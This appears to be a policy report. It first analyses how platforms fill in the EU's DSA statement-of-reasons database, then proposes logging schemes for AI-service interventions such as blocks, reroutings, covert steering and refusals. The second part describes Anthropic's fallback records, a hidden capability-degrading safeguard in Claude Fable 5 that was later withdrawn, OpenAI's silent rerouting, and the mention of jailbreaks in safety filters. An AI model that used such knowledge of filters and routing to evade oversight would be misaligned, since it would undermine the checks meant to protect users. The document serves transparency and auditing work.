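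The free-text field for facts and circumstances is required and allows 5,000 characters. Kaushal and colleagues found the same template in 99.5% of Google Shopping's statements. It lists the kinds of information the company considers, such as product data and website quality, but gives no facts about the case. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements to report that it had investigated on its own initiative, which the source field already records. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts, to report only that the item violated the terms of use.

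Data from the two automation flags contradict the companies' own reports. Facebook's transparency report for April to September 2023 attributes 94% of its content removals to automation, yet Facebook never selected "fully automated" in the database. TikTok reported automatic removal for 45% of content (excluding adverts) in one place and 95% in the other. X classed 74% of its actions against accounts as automated in its report but declared no automation in its database statements. X also reported more than two million actions in 54 days but filed only 466,000 statements in the database's first 100 days, which partly overlap with those 54 days.

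Some of this is a problem of definition. The Commission's guidance describes a decision as fully automated when no human intervenes in the "decision-process", but Trujillo and colleagues found no explanation of where that process begins and ends. Meta employs people to check how accurate its software is, and it may count their work as human intervention. Trujillo and colleagues suggest classing a decision as fully automated if nobody looked at the particular item, and replacing the yes-or-no flag for detection with the three values used for decisions. The unclear definition doesn't excuse X, because its own report describes machine-learning models that sometimes act without review.

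In a smaller mistake, Snapchat credited several hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", which under the DSA are organisations that a national authority has approved. At the time, no authority had approved any. Snapchat has an in-house programme with the same name, and the familiar name apparently led its staff to treat the two as the same.

### Overlap inside the category list

The marketplace could also correctly file its nicotine listing under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" instead of "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products". The keywords for "other violation" include "goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform", which describes the listing exactly.

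This is Ranucci and colleagues' main argument, and the published schema is enough to make it. The keywords for the residual category also include nudity, adult sexual material and age-specific restrictions, while "protection of minors" has a keyword for age-specific restrictions concerning minors. The categories would overlap even without these keywords, because anything that a platform's terms forbid is by definition a violation of its terms. A platform that removes a scam can truthfully choose either "scams and fraud" or "other violation", and the schema has no rule for choosing between them. The word "other" implies that the specific category should come first, but Ranucci and colleagues find no instruction that says so.

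Their second argument is that the list consists of harms, while many of a platform's rules have nothing to do with harm. Terms and conditions also cover who may open an account, how a seller proves its identity and what format an advert must have. Only the residual category fits decisions based on those rules. Data from Kaushal and colleagues suggest that there are many such decisions. Google Shopping submitted 52% of all the statements in their sample, and 37% of its decisions were about promotional text or graphics laid over a product photo. That one formatting rule accounts for nearly a fifth of everything in the database over those ten days, and it does not clearly fit any of the 14 named subjects.

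Ranucci and colleagues also tried to measure the problem. In July 2026 they collected 447 English-language documents containing the terms and conditions of 31 large services and split them into passages. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then compared each passage with the categories and could assign several. Of its 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) went to "other violation", far more than to any other category. "Other violation" was also the only category the model found in the terms of all 31 services. The disputed 17th category hardly affects the result, since the model used it just 31 times.

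However, the model's labels agreed poorly with a human reader's. One of the three researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages by hand without seeing the model's answers. Only about 30% of the model's labels matched the researcher's (a precision of 0.298), and for "other violation" the figure was 12%. The model also missed more than half of the labels the researcher had assigned. With only one human reader, the test cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the model, the reader or the categories themselves. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument mainly on the schema.

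Some of the paper's figures also disagree. Unsafe products make up 17.5% of the assignments for e-commerce services in the text but 20.5% in the table. The share of election-related rules at Meta's services is 9.9% in the text and 15.6% in the table. A different denominator can't explain all the gaps, because the table's figures are higher in these two cases but the text's are higher for data protection. One set may be left over from an earlier run. Both sets show that the categories suit some services much better than others. Rules about unsafe products are common in the terms of marketplaces and almost absent from those of pornography sites. The model found only two of the 14 named subjects in Wikipedia's terms.

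Ranucci and colleagues infer from the 21.4% figure that platforms may have innocent reasons for using the catch-all so often. They argue that a model has no legal risk to avoid and no compliance costs, yet it still assigned the catch-all more than any other category. This inference is the weakest part of the paper. The precision for that category is very low, and the model's task was different, because a platform has to pick one category, whereas the model could add "other violation" to a passage it had already labelled as fraud, and did so 352 times. Every prohibition is literally a term that somebody could violate, so a model that labelled carefully might have added "other violation" to nearly all of them. The experiment supports the claim that the categories overlap, but it can't be used to predict which category an honest platform would choose if it could pick only one.

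"Cyber violence against women" shows a different kind of overlap. The model assigned it 19 times, and in 18 of those cases it also assigned plain "cyber violence". Platforms write their rules in gender-neutral language, so a moderator can't choose between the two from the rule alone and would have to know who the victim was.

### A close reading of 25 statements

Counting codes can't show whether a statement would help its reader. Brandes examined this in two steps. He first drew up ten questions that a record of a decision should answer and checked the schema's fields against them. The fields cover two questions in part and four in full: what material the platform considered, who decided, under which rule, and what restriction followed. The schema has no field for the other four, so a platform can't record why the case was open to doubt, what conditions the restriction depends on, whether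 somebody else could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. Kaushal and colleagues had also noticed that the schema has no field for how to challenge a decision, although Article 17 requires this information in the notice to the user.

In the second step, Brandes read 25 real statements. To select them, he put the 396 platforms in random order and took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026 from each, skipping platforms that had none. Two statements come from later in the month because of errors in the database. The sample includes Reddit, Pinterest, Airbnb and the Chrome Web Store, along with national marketplaces and a news site.

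In 18 of the 25 statements, the platform did not explain why the item broke the rule. Fifteen of those repeated the ground or the category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but not what in the item had broken it. The remaining seven statements gave an explanation, though some were brief. For example, one platform rejected a photo for a "Photo Quality Issue", and another restricted an item because it contained second-hand products. If only a statement of fact about the particular item counts as an explanation, 24 of the 25 fail. In the one that passes, a store removed a browser extension and named two permissions that the extension had requested but did not use.

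The schema has a dedicated field for this explanation, and Brandes had expected most platforms to use it properly. Making a field compulsory evidently doesn't ensure that platforms answer it. One platform typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts, which a check for blank fields would accept. Another explained that its team didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work. The requirement led to a false entry, which is arguably worse than a missing one.

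The sample is very small. It includes one statement per platform, which gives a small marketplace the same weight as a company that files millions, so 18 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole database. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. He also settled on the stricter reading only after seeing 13 of the statements, although he reports the original rule first. The difference between 18 and 24 roughly shows how much the count depends on the reader's judgement. Even by the lenient count, most of the sampled platforms gave no reason that a user could dispute.

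### Schema design or platform incentives

The vague reporting has two main explanations. The schema may not fit many of the decisions, or platforms may give as little information as the rules allow, to save effort or protect themselves. The remedy depends on the cause, because if the schema is at fault, stricter enforcement will only produce more badly completed forms.

The schema clearly causes some of this. Facebook could not have reported an account as an account. Google Shopping has no obvious category for a badly formatted photo. A conscientious employee at any platform could file the same scam under two headings. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second required field for the type of rule (harm-based, commercial, procedural or eligibility), so that a platform would have to name a harm only when there was one. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tried it yet.

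But the schema can't explain why platforms left optional fields blank. A platform that was unsure between two categories could have entered both, and almost none did. Trujillo and colleagues would make the keywords compulsory for this reason. A lack of suitable values also doesn't explain why YouTube gave "other" as the keyword for every case, or why TikTok put one stock sentence in a field that allows 5,000 characters. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that the broadest category may also feel safest to a company that fears enforcement. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it, and companies that were only saving effort would produce the same data.

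Haste is a third possibility. The Commission published the draft schema on 21 June 2023, and the largest platforms had to comply with the law from late August. Keller warned that they would have to rebuild their systems at the last minute. YouTube's note about its unfinished mapping is consistent with this, and the four large studies all describe those first months. But if haste were the whole explanation, the reporting should have improved by now, and Brandes's statements, which date from three years later, still mostly lack reasons. Ranucci and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, who found that platforms continued to follow different procedures after the Commission revised the schema in July 2025. They concluded that compliance was unclear despite clear specifications.

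Design seems the better explanation for the large residual category, and low effort for the blank fields and stock phrases. The studies can't separate the effects of these two causes more exactly, because none of them observed how a platform chooses a code.

Some of the database's limitations are defensible. Platforms submitted about 12 million statements a day in November 2023, too many to explain individually. The database also has to exclude personal data. Keller points out that this rules out most links to the content, since a web address often contains a user's name and the page behind it may describe other people. Without the content, outsiders can't check whether a code was correct, and millions of statements become almost impossible to tell apart. Keller's example is Facebook's twenty-thousandth automated nudity removal of the week. Brandes doesn't count the missing appeal route as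 a defect, because the user receives that information privately and the public copy has a different purpose.

The volume of decisions is a good reason to use templates, but templates can be specific. Google Shopping and Facebook both used stock phrases in the field that identifies the clause they relied on. Google Shopping's phrases included "promotional overlay on image", from which a seller could work out what to fix. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms every time. The privacy rule doesn't justify the blank fields either. Facebook could have entered the keyword "nudity" without identifying anyone, and if a public record can't include the picture, an outsider can learn what kind of picture it was only from the keyword.

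## Recording what was done: blocks, edits and rerouting

An AI service can block an output, much as a marketplace removes a listing, but it can also edit the text or have a different model write it, often without the user noticing. Its log therefore needs action codes for edits and rerouting, which the EU's list of restrictions doesn't have.

If a service uses one code, "modified", for everything short of a block, an auditor can't tell from the code what changed, whether the answer lost its meaning or whether the service told the user. Suppose a model answers a question about a painkiller with "Never take more than eight tablets a day. Dr Lopez can tell you more." One service replaces the doctor's name with the word NAME. Another deletes the sentence about the tablets because a filter flags doses. A third leaves the answer unchanged and adds a helpline number. All three log "modified", although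 only the second deleted a safety warning.

### The action codes

A list that covers these cases and the others that AI services produce needs about eleven codes. Each code has a test that distinguishes it from the codes most similar to it.

| Action code | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked before output | The service stopped the request before the model wrote anything. | The model produced no words. |
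| Stopped midway | The service ended an answer that the model was still writing. | The model produced some words but hadn't finished. |
| Withheld | The service kept a finished answer from the user. | The model had finished, and the user received none of it. |
| Masked | The service replaced particular items, such as names, with placeholders. | Putting the items back restores the model's answer exactly. |
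| Warning added | The service attached text of its own. | Deleting the addition leaves the model's answer word for word. |
| Rewritten | The service changed the model's text in any other way, including by cutting sentences. | An original exists, and neither of the two tests above recovers it. |
| Rerouted | The service sent the request to a different model because of its content. | Without the safety rule, another model would have answered. |
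| Steered | The service changed the prompt or the model's internal workings because of the request's content. | The expected model wrote the answer, but not under its normal settings. |
| Declined | The model refused in its own words. | No filter acted, and the user got nothing they asked for. |
| Partly answered | The model left something out on safety grounds. | No filter acted, no fuller original exists, and the user got some of what they asked for. |
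| Annotated only | A filter flagged something, and the service changed nothing. | The user received what they would have received without the filter. |

"Annotated only" belongs in the list so that one log can hold both detections and interventions, but a company should leave it out of its intervention totals. "Steered" doesn't cover instructions that a service gives its model for every request, because those don't depend on what the user asked.

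"Rerouted" applies only when the service itself switches the model. If users of Anthropic's chat service turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can send the same message to a weaker model themselves. During some safety checks, OpenAI has shown a notice offering a retry with a faster, possibly less capable model, and a user who accepts has made a new request.

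Three more fields add the details that "modified" leaves out. The *change* field holds the affected passage and its replacement or, if the request was rerouted, the names of the two models. The *loss* field records whether the user lost nothing, a detail or the main point, or "unknown" if there is no original to compare. In the painkiller example, the masked name is a detail and the deleted warning is the main point. The *notice* field records whether the user could find out about the change at the time, on request, only from general documents, or not at all.

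A log also needs one field for the whole request that records what the user received. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses a four-point scale that is close to what this field needs. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative 3, and a full answer 4. Splitting level 3 would suit a log better, since a partial answer and a referral to someone else are different outcomes. The *outcome* field can then have four values: full answer, partial answer, alternatives or advice only, and nothing.

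### Anthropic's fallback record

Anthropic has the most detailed public record of a rerouting. When one Claude model refuses a request and another takes over, the API can insert a "fallback" block into the response at the point of the handover. In this block, "from" names the model that declined, "to" names the model that continued, and "trigger" gives the reason as the type "refusal" and a category such as "cyber", which can be null here too.

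The "to" part matters because the destination varies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests currently go from Fable 5 to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The "to" part always gives the exact model, but the "from" part is slightly less reliable. If the model that declined the request is the one the developer asked for, Anthropic repeats whatever name the developer typed.

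Each response also contains a list called "usage.iterations", with one entry for every model that tried to answer and the amount of text it produced. Anthropic bills customers from this list. The list is a better audit record than the fallback block, which is missing or misleading in two situations.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that took over. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and it saves the customer from paying for a refusal that would probably happen again. Because no model declines these later requests, the responses contain no fallback block and no trigger. A log built only from fallback blocks would show one rerouted answer when the user may have received ten. Software can recognise these responses because the usage list has a "fallback_message" entry but no entry for the model the developer requested.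 Their code should be "rerouted", with a pointer to the original refusal in a *caused by* field, because the responses don't repeat the reason.

The fallback block is misleading when a filter stops a model partway through an answer and the developer has asked for answers whole rather than streamed. The API then drops the unfinished text, and the second model starts afresh without seeing it. The fallback block comes first in the response, as it would if the first model had written nothing. Only the usage list shows that the first model produced output, so a logging program should check the first model's output count there before it chooses between "blocked before output" and "stopped midway". The count shows how much text was dropped, but not its content.

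In a streamed answer, the first model's unfinished text stays in place, including the words that came just before the filter acted. The second model continues from where the first one stopped, and the block marks that point. An investigator who looked only at the model name at the top of the stream would attribute the whole answer to the model that declined.

The same refusal also leads to different actions in different products. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but its API returns a plain refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Any difference in block rates between the two would mostly reflect these different defaults.

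### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A record of a fallback exists only if the company chooses to create one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a copy of it). In the company's apps, requests that set off these filters went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic took a different approach to requests for help with building the most advanced language models.

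Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document published with Fable 5. The passage covered requests for work such as large-scale training systems and AI chip design. The safeguard for these requests would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand them over to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by methods such as changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

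The passage is no longer in the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records in its 11 June changelog entry that the company replaced the safeguard. A later section describes the first version only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and adds that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. Anthropic tracked these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model and found no increase in distress with the version it released.

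Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the original safeguard switched users to a less capable model, but the original passage ruled that out. Rerouting changes the model's name, which a customer can record. Under the original safeguard, a customer's log would presumably have shown a normal answer from Fable 5, so the list needs "steered" as a separate code.

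Anthropic gave several reasons. It worried about speeding up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. It also gave a technical reason for secrecy, in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust. That takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false alarms.

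The objections came from AI safety experts as well as from people who already disliked Anthropic's policies. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, calling the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic may restrict its product and calls the visible filters intellectually consistent. He objects that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and that the secrecy made a safety measure look like protection of a commercial lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Others feared for academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever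 seen*.

Anthropic backed down within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", began visibly rerouting flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and had the API return a reason for the refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks secrecy does more harm than a visible switch, because it makes every odd answer about machine learning suspect. He argues that it would be much worse for 3% of requests to come from people who fear sabotage than to openly downgrade 0.3%. He agrees that a visible switch lets attackers see exactly which requests the filter catches, and that the company must then block far more to compensate.

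The argument about probing is a reason not to tell users at the time, but it doesn't rule out keeping a record for an auditor. Attackers learn nothing from a confidential log that lists the action as "steered" and the notice as "general documents only". An auditor could have used such a log to check the 0.03% figure, which, as Mowshowitz notes, many people online confidently disbelieved. The log wouldn't have satisfied Lambert, who needed to know whether he could rely on the answer in front of him.

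Steering can also help the user. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's refusal but shapes it to include an explanation and constructive alternatives. The code for steering should therefore be neutral, and the loss and outcome fields should show whether the user was worse off.

### When the model holds back

Mowshowitz also argues in Anthropic's defence that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways that users can't see, mostly through training. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, does this by design. OpenAI's older o3 model learned to judge the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues give two versions of a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same figures, but o3 answered the technical version in full and refused the blunter one.

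Safe-completion training instead scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the model's reward. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A general answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.5. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with similar safety ratings.

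When a model limits its own answer, there is no intervention to log, because no filter acts and no fuller version is cut down. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies only with a broad overview of well-known methods. A user or anyone reading the log may mistake that overview for the whole answer.

Even an answer that is open about its limits can be hard to code. When asked the technical fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give any figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Yuan and colleagues present this as a safe completion, but by the tests above it is "declined", with the outcome "alternatives or advice only", because the user received none of the figures. A workable rule is to use "partly answered" only if the answer states its own limit, or if a reviewer who has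 the policy judges that the model applied it. The log should record which condition was met.

It is also unclear whether switching models counts as an intervention when the purpose is to help, as in ChatGPT's handling of emotional conversations. Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, one message at a time, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI explains in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it routes conversations showing signs of acute distress this way and that mental health experts guided the changes. The Decoder points out that Turley's wording covers much more than acute distress.

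Paying users objected to the routing. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they couldn't turn it off and that it wasn't clear when a switch happened, and one complained of "silent overrides". The right code is "rerouted", even though the new model may well have given better answers, because the user chose one model and the content of the message led the service to use another. The notice field would be "on request". If the user had left the choice of model to ChatGPT, the comparison should be between the model that answered and the one the system would have picked without the safety rule, because ChatGPT also switches models for questions that need more thought, and those switches aren't interventions.

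OpenAI also rerouted users of its coding tool, Codex, before telling them. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's plan to add notices for people its security checks had moved off the new model. By the end of April 2026, according to the developer blog *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), users could check the model field in a response to see whether they had been rerouted.

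### What to count

Anthropic has published three figures about interventions in Fable 5. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, the hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, and 20.9% of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks, ran into a refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. The figures cover different filters and kinds of work, but they also use different units, which alone can change a rate substantially. If a filter stops one model call in 1,000 at random, about 18% of sessions with 200 calls will contain at least one stop.

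The log should have one row for each intervention. Counting responses doesn't work because a single response from Anthropic's API can contain a refusal, a handover and an answer. Counting only requests would hide the difference between one masked phone number and a chain of three refusals.

Counting interventions also has a weakness, because the total depends on how a company builds its service. Anthropic lets developers name up to three fallback models. If the first two models decline and the third answers, the log has two stops and two reroutings, even though the user got an answer. An agent that splits a task among several helpers may get a refusal from each. So every row also needs a request ID, shared by everything that follows from one instruction by a user or a customer's program. A company can then publish the number of interventions by action code, the number of requests affected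 and the number of requests that left the user with nothing, all against the total number of requests. AI providers may not be able to do this for their business customers, because they see separate calls and can't always tell which ones belong together.

Anthropic advises developers to record one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, and to watch the gap between the two totals. Sticky routing can make that gap misleadingly small. Suppose one conversation has a refusal, a fallback answer and then five more answers from the fallback model, while five other users each get a refusal and no answer. Both totals are six, so the gap is zero. With the "caused by" field, a developer can exclude the five follow-on answers from the comparison.

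In the invented case of the network administrator, three rows with the same request ID replace "blocked: policy":

| Field | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:14 | 14:02:15 | 14:02:24 |
| Action code | Stopped midway | Rerouted | Masked |
| Change | 120 words by Model A discarded | From Model A to Model B | One phone number replaced with PHONE |
| Caused by | (blank) | Row 1 | (blank) |
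| Loss | The main point | Unknown | A detail |
| Notice | None | None | At the time, from the word PHONE |

The regulator's figures are now three interventions, one affected request and no unanswered requests. The outcome for the whole request is "part of an answer" because the administrator asked both how attackers exploit the flaw and how to check for it, and Model B explained only how to check. The omission doesn't get its own row because the answer doesn't show whether Model B withheld the information for safety or missed half of the question because it is a weaker model.

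## Recording why: harm, rule and trigger

In the invented case of the network administrator, several facts explain why a filter stopped Model A's answer. The text could have helped somebody break into a computer. A clause of the usage policy, which is company policy and not law, forbids that kind of help. A particular filter flagged the unfinished answer with a score above the company's limit. You can't work out any of these facts from the others, so the harm, the ground (law, policy or commercial term), the detector, the stage and the severity each need their own field.

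A log also needs a *rule* field for the clause and the version in force that day, and a *confidence* field for how certain the detection was. The detector field should include the detector's version, and services that run agents need extra stage values for tool calls and tool replies.

### Separate fields or one long list

Suppose a service uses five of the eleven action codes and has 14 harms, three grounds and two stages. A flat list with a code for every combination needs 5 × 14 × 3 × 2 = 420 codes. Four separate fields need 5 + 14 + 3 + 2 = 24 values. Adding "no harm alleged" later would take one more value in the harm field or 30 more codes in the flat list. If the company instead added a severity scale with four levels, the separate fields would need 28 values and the flat list 1,680 codes.

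A flat list of 420 codes would be too long to maintain, so a company would keep a few combinations and lose the rest, as in Anthropic's list, where "bio" identifies a harm but no rule. Even with the full list, an analyst counting self-harm cases would have to add up 30 codes, and would get the wrong total by forgetting one.

Separate fields also give reviewers more to fill in and more chances to make mistakes. If a reviewer gets each of four fields right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 81% of records will be fully correct. Software can reduce this problem by filling in the action, stage, detector and scores, since it already has that data. Identifying the harm usually takes judgement, as does identifying the ground when a filter enforces more than one rule.

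Separate fields also allow impossible combinations. "Blocked before output" can't go with a flagged answer, because there was no answer, and that rules out 42 of the 420 combinations. Nobody would create those 42 codes in a flat list, but with separate fields somebody has to think of the rule and write it into the schema. It is easy to exclude valid combinations that look impossible. For example, "stopped midway" can go with a flagged prompt if a filter is still checking the prompt when the model starts to write.

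### Choosing a list of harms

The closest thing to a standard list comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its safety benchmark, which sorts dangerous or undesirable answers into 12 hazards:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
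- nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy;
- contextual, meaning harmful only in some settings: sexual content and specialised advice.

MLCommons uses 12 hazard categories for its benchmark, each with a definition that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers. For example, an answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. A reviewer couldn't draw that line from a label like "dangerous" alone.

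Ghosh and colleagues use "hazard" for a possible source of harm, and "risk" for the combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. They add that the list was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. The same caution applies to the harm field in a log, which records how a filter classified the content. A company that adds up the entries in this field and calls the total "harms prevented" is claiming too much.

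The list is too coarse in places for logging. "Nonviolent crimes" covers hacking, fraud, arson, drug offences, labour trafficking and the illegal manufacture of guns, so a regulator could not use it to count hacking cases.

The hazards also overlap. For example, a request for a message threatening to publish an ex-partner's nude photos and home address fits three of the published definitions: sex-related crime (sharing intimate content without consent), nonviolent crime (the threat) and breach of privacy (the address). The overlap doesn't matter in the benchmark, because the people labeling answers only decide whether an answer is unacceptable under any hazard. In a log, though, someone has to choose which hazard to record.

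Open safety classifiers, which are filters anyone can download, differ in how many harm categories they use. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on one such filter, puts the usual number at roughly 9 to 14, but Google's ShieldGemma has only four, according to *TRACE* (2026). Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 (*Bielik Guard*, 2026), and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 has a two-level list (*Opir*, 2026). BeaverTails, a dataset for training such filters, also has 14 categories (Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, *Cannot or Should Not?*, 2024).

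| List | Harm values | How finely it sorts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 4 | Sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment; self-harm has no value of its own |
| AILuminate | 12 | Hacking, fraud and arson share one value |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12, plus 9 finer risks | Broad categories with some detail added |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | Based on the MLCommons hazards |
| BeaverTails | 14 | Animal abuse has its own value; hacking has none |
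| HaloGuard 1.0 | 29, divided into 2,416 subcategories | Hacking, fraud and property crime are separate |

A company can merge detailed codes into broader ones, but it can't recover the detail from the broader codes alone. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses a *crosswalk* (a table that maps one list of codes to another) to merge the 12 AILuminate hazards into seven categories, so that each has enough training examples. For comparisons with the benchmark, each category expands back into its original hazards, which the paper calls "a lossy but consistent transformation". It is lossy because a merged category expands into all of its hazards, without showing which one the text contained.

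That is a reason to log in detail and report in broad categories. But *HaloGuard 1.0* lists three problems with detailed categories: too few examples in each, inconsistent boundaries and mislabelled cases. Its developers use the subcategories to build and check training data, while the running filter returns a much shorter label.

A log could similarly use about a dozen harms for counting, each with an optional subcategory. Ranucci and colleagues suggest something like this for the EU database, where each type of service would add its own values to a common core. For an AI service, a reasonable core would be the 12 AILuminate hazards, with hacking split into its own category, plus "other harm" and "no harm alleged".

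Jailbreaks don't belong on the list because a jailbreak is a way of asking, but several filters put them there. *Bielik Guard* describes one such filter, Granite Guardian, which covers jailbreaking and unsupported answers alongside violence and sexual content. If somebody uses a jailbreak to ask for a nerve gas recipe, a single field can record only "jailbreak" or "weapons", and an auditor would want to know both. A separate yes-or-no field for attempts to get round the safeguards solves this.

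### Which rule, and what kind of rule

The "frontier_llm" code is a good test of the ground field because Anthropic ties it to its commercial terms, but a spokesperson quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez also cited national security. The US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and the safeguard is meant to stop people from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by optimising chips that adversaries have developed.

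A user at a Californian start-up that is training a rival chatbot would presumably get the code "frontier_llm". So would a user who has no plans to build a chatbot but is tuning software for a chip made in a country the US considers an adversary. An auditor who wanted to know how often Anthropic uses the safeguard to protect its own business couldn't tell these cases apart.

Part of the confusion is that "commercial terms" and "national security" answer different questions. A commercial term is a rule, while damage to national security is a harm. With separate fields, the start-up's refusal could have "no harm alleged" and "commercial term". The chip engineer's would have "other harm", with a note about national security, and whichever rule Anthropic relied on. The spokesperson's quoted statement doesn't tie the national security reason to a particular law or clause, so only Anthropic could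 fill in that field. (Anthropic has also said that it worried about helping rivals with weaker safeguards, which would be a third kind of entry.)

The code also affects billing and routing. When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the code is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", but not if it is "cyber", "general_harms" or null. Anthropic says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it measured few false positives in the three charged categories as of September 2026. Its default fallback also uses the code to decide which model, if any, should try the request next. A log should therefore keep the provider's original code unchanged and add the new fields beside it, because without that code no one could check a bill or explain a rerouting.

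The ground field should record the rule the company relied on, not every rule the content might have broken. A phishing email breaks a usage policy and probably several laws. If the log had to list the laws, someone with legal training would have to review every block, which was Keller's objection to the EU's draft schema. "Law" should be rare in this field, and an auditor should expect a named statute next to it.

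The rule field needs a version because companies rewrite their policies. A block that was correct under September's wording may look like a mistake to someone reading November's.

### What set off the intervention

Software can fill in the detector and the stage automatically. Severity and confidence are harder because detectors label them loosely or report only one of them. HaloGuard returns a confidence score for its main category, based on the probability the model assigns to the label. According to *Bielik Guard*, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has three severity levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. But "controversial" sounds more like doubt about whether the text is harmful than moderate harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* also sorts its policies into four risk tiers, with chemical weapons in the top one. The tier applies to the policy, so it doesn't show how serious a particular text was.

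The log should store the score, the name of the scale and the threshold. A confidence of 0.86 is just above a blocking threshold of 0.80 but far above one of 0.30. If the detector gives no severity, the entry should be "not provided", because people tend to read a blank as low severity.

### When the model gives its own reason

When a model writes a refusal itself, there is no filter to record a reason, so someone has to infer it from the text. Von Recum and colleagues tried this in 2024 with refusals from public training datasets. They drew up 16 categories in two groups. "Should not" covers requests such as those that are illegal, invade privacy or conflict with the developer's instructions. "Cannot" covers limits such as missing skills or a lack of knowledge about events after the model's training data ends. Eight people then labelled 8,650 refusals, with one person labelling each refusal.

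Von Recum and colleagues wanted categories that didn't overlap, but gave up on the idea. For example, a text-only model that is asked for a gory picture can refuse both because it shouldn't make the picture and because it can't. In the labelled set, 72.4% of refusals had one label, 25.5% had two, and about 2% had three or four. The true share with several reasons may be higher, because GPT-4o had suggested a single label for each case before a person checked it. Von Recum and colleagues also left out a category for ethical objections, because models included such objections in nearly every other kind of refusal.

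Later work puts the action and the reason in separate layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the 3,200 results. The models declined in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal objection, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules or policies, and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. The 1% figure is low partly because every prompt was harmful. Li and colleagues left out another 2% of requests that triggered a separate safety filter, because their scheme covers only what a model writes.

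The 6% is the important figure for an audit because it shows that models rarely mention a policy when they refuse, so a log's ground and rule fields can't be filled in from the refusal text. The stated reason also depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. Both models received the same prompts, so the gap probably reflects how the companies trained them to write refusals more than any difference in their rules.

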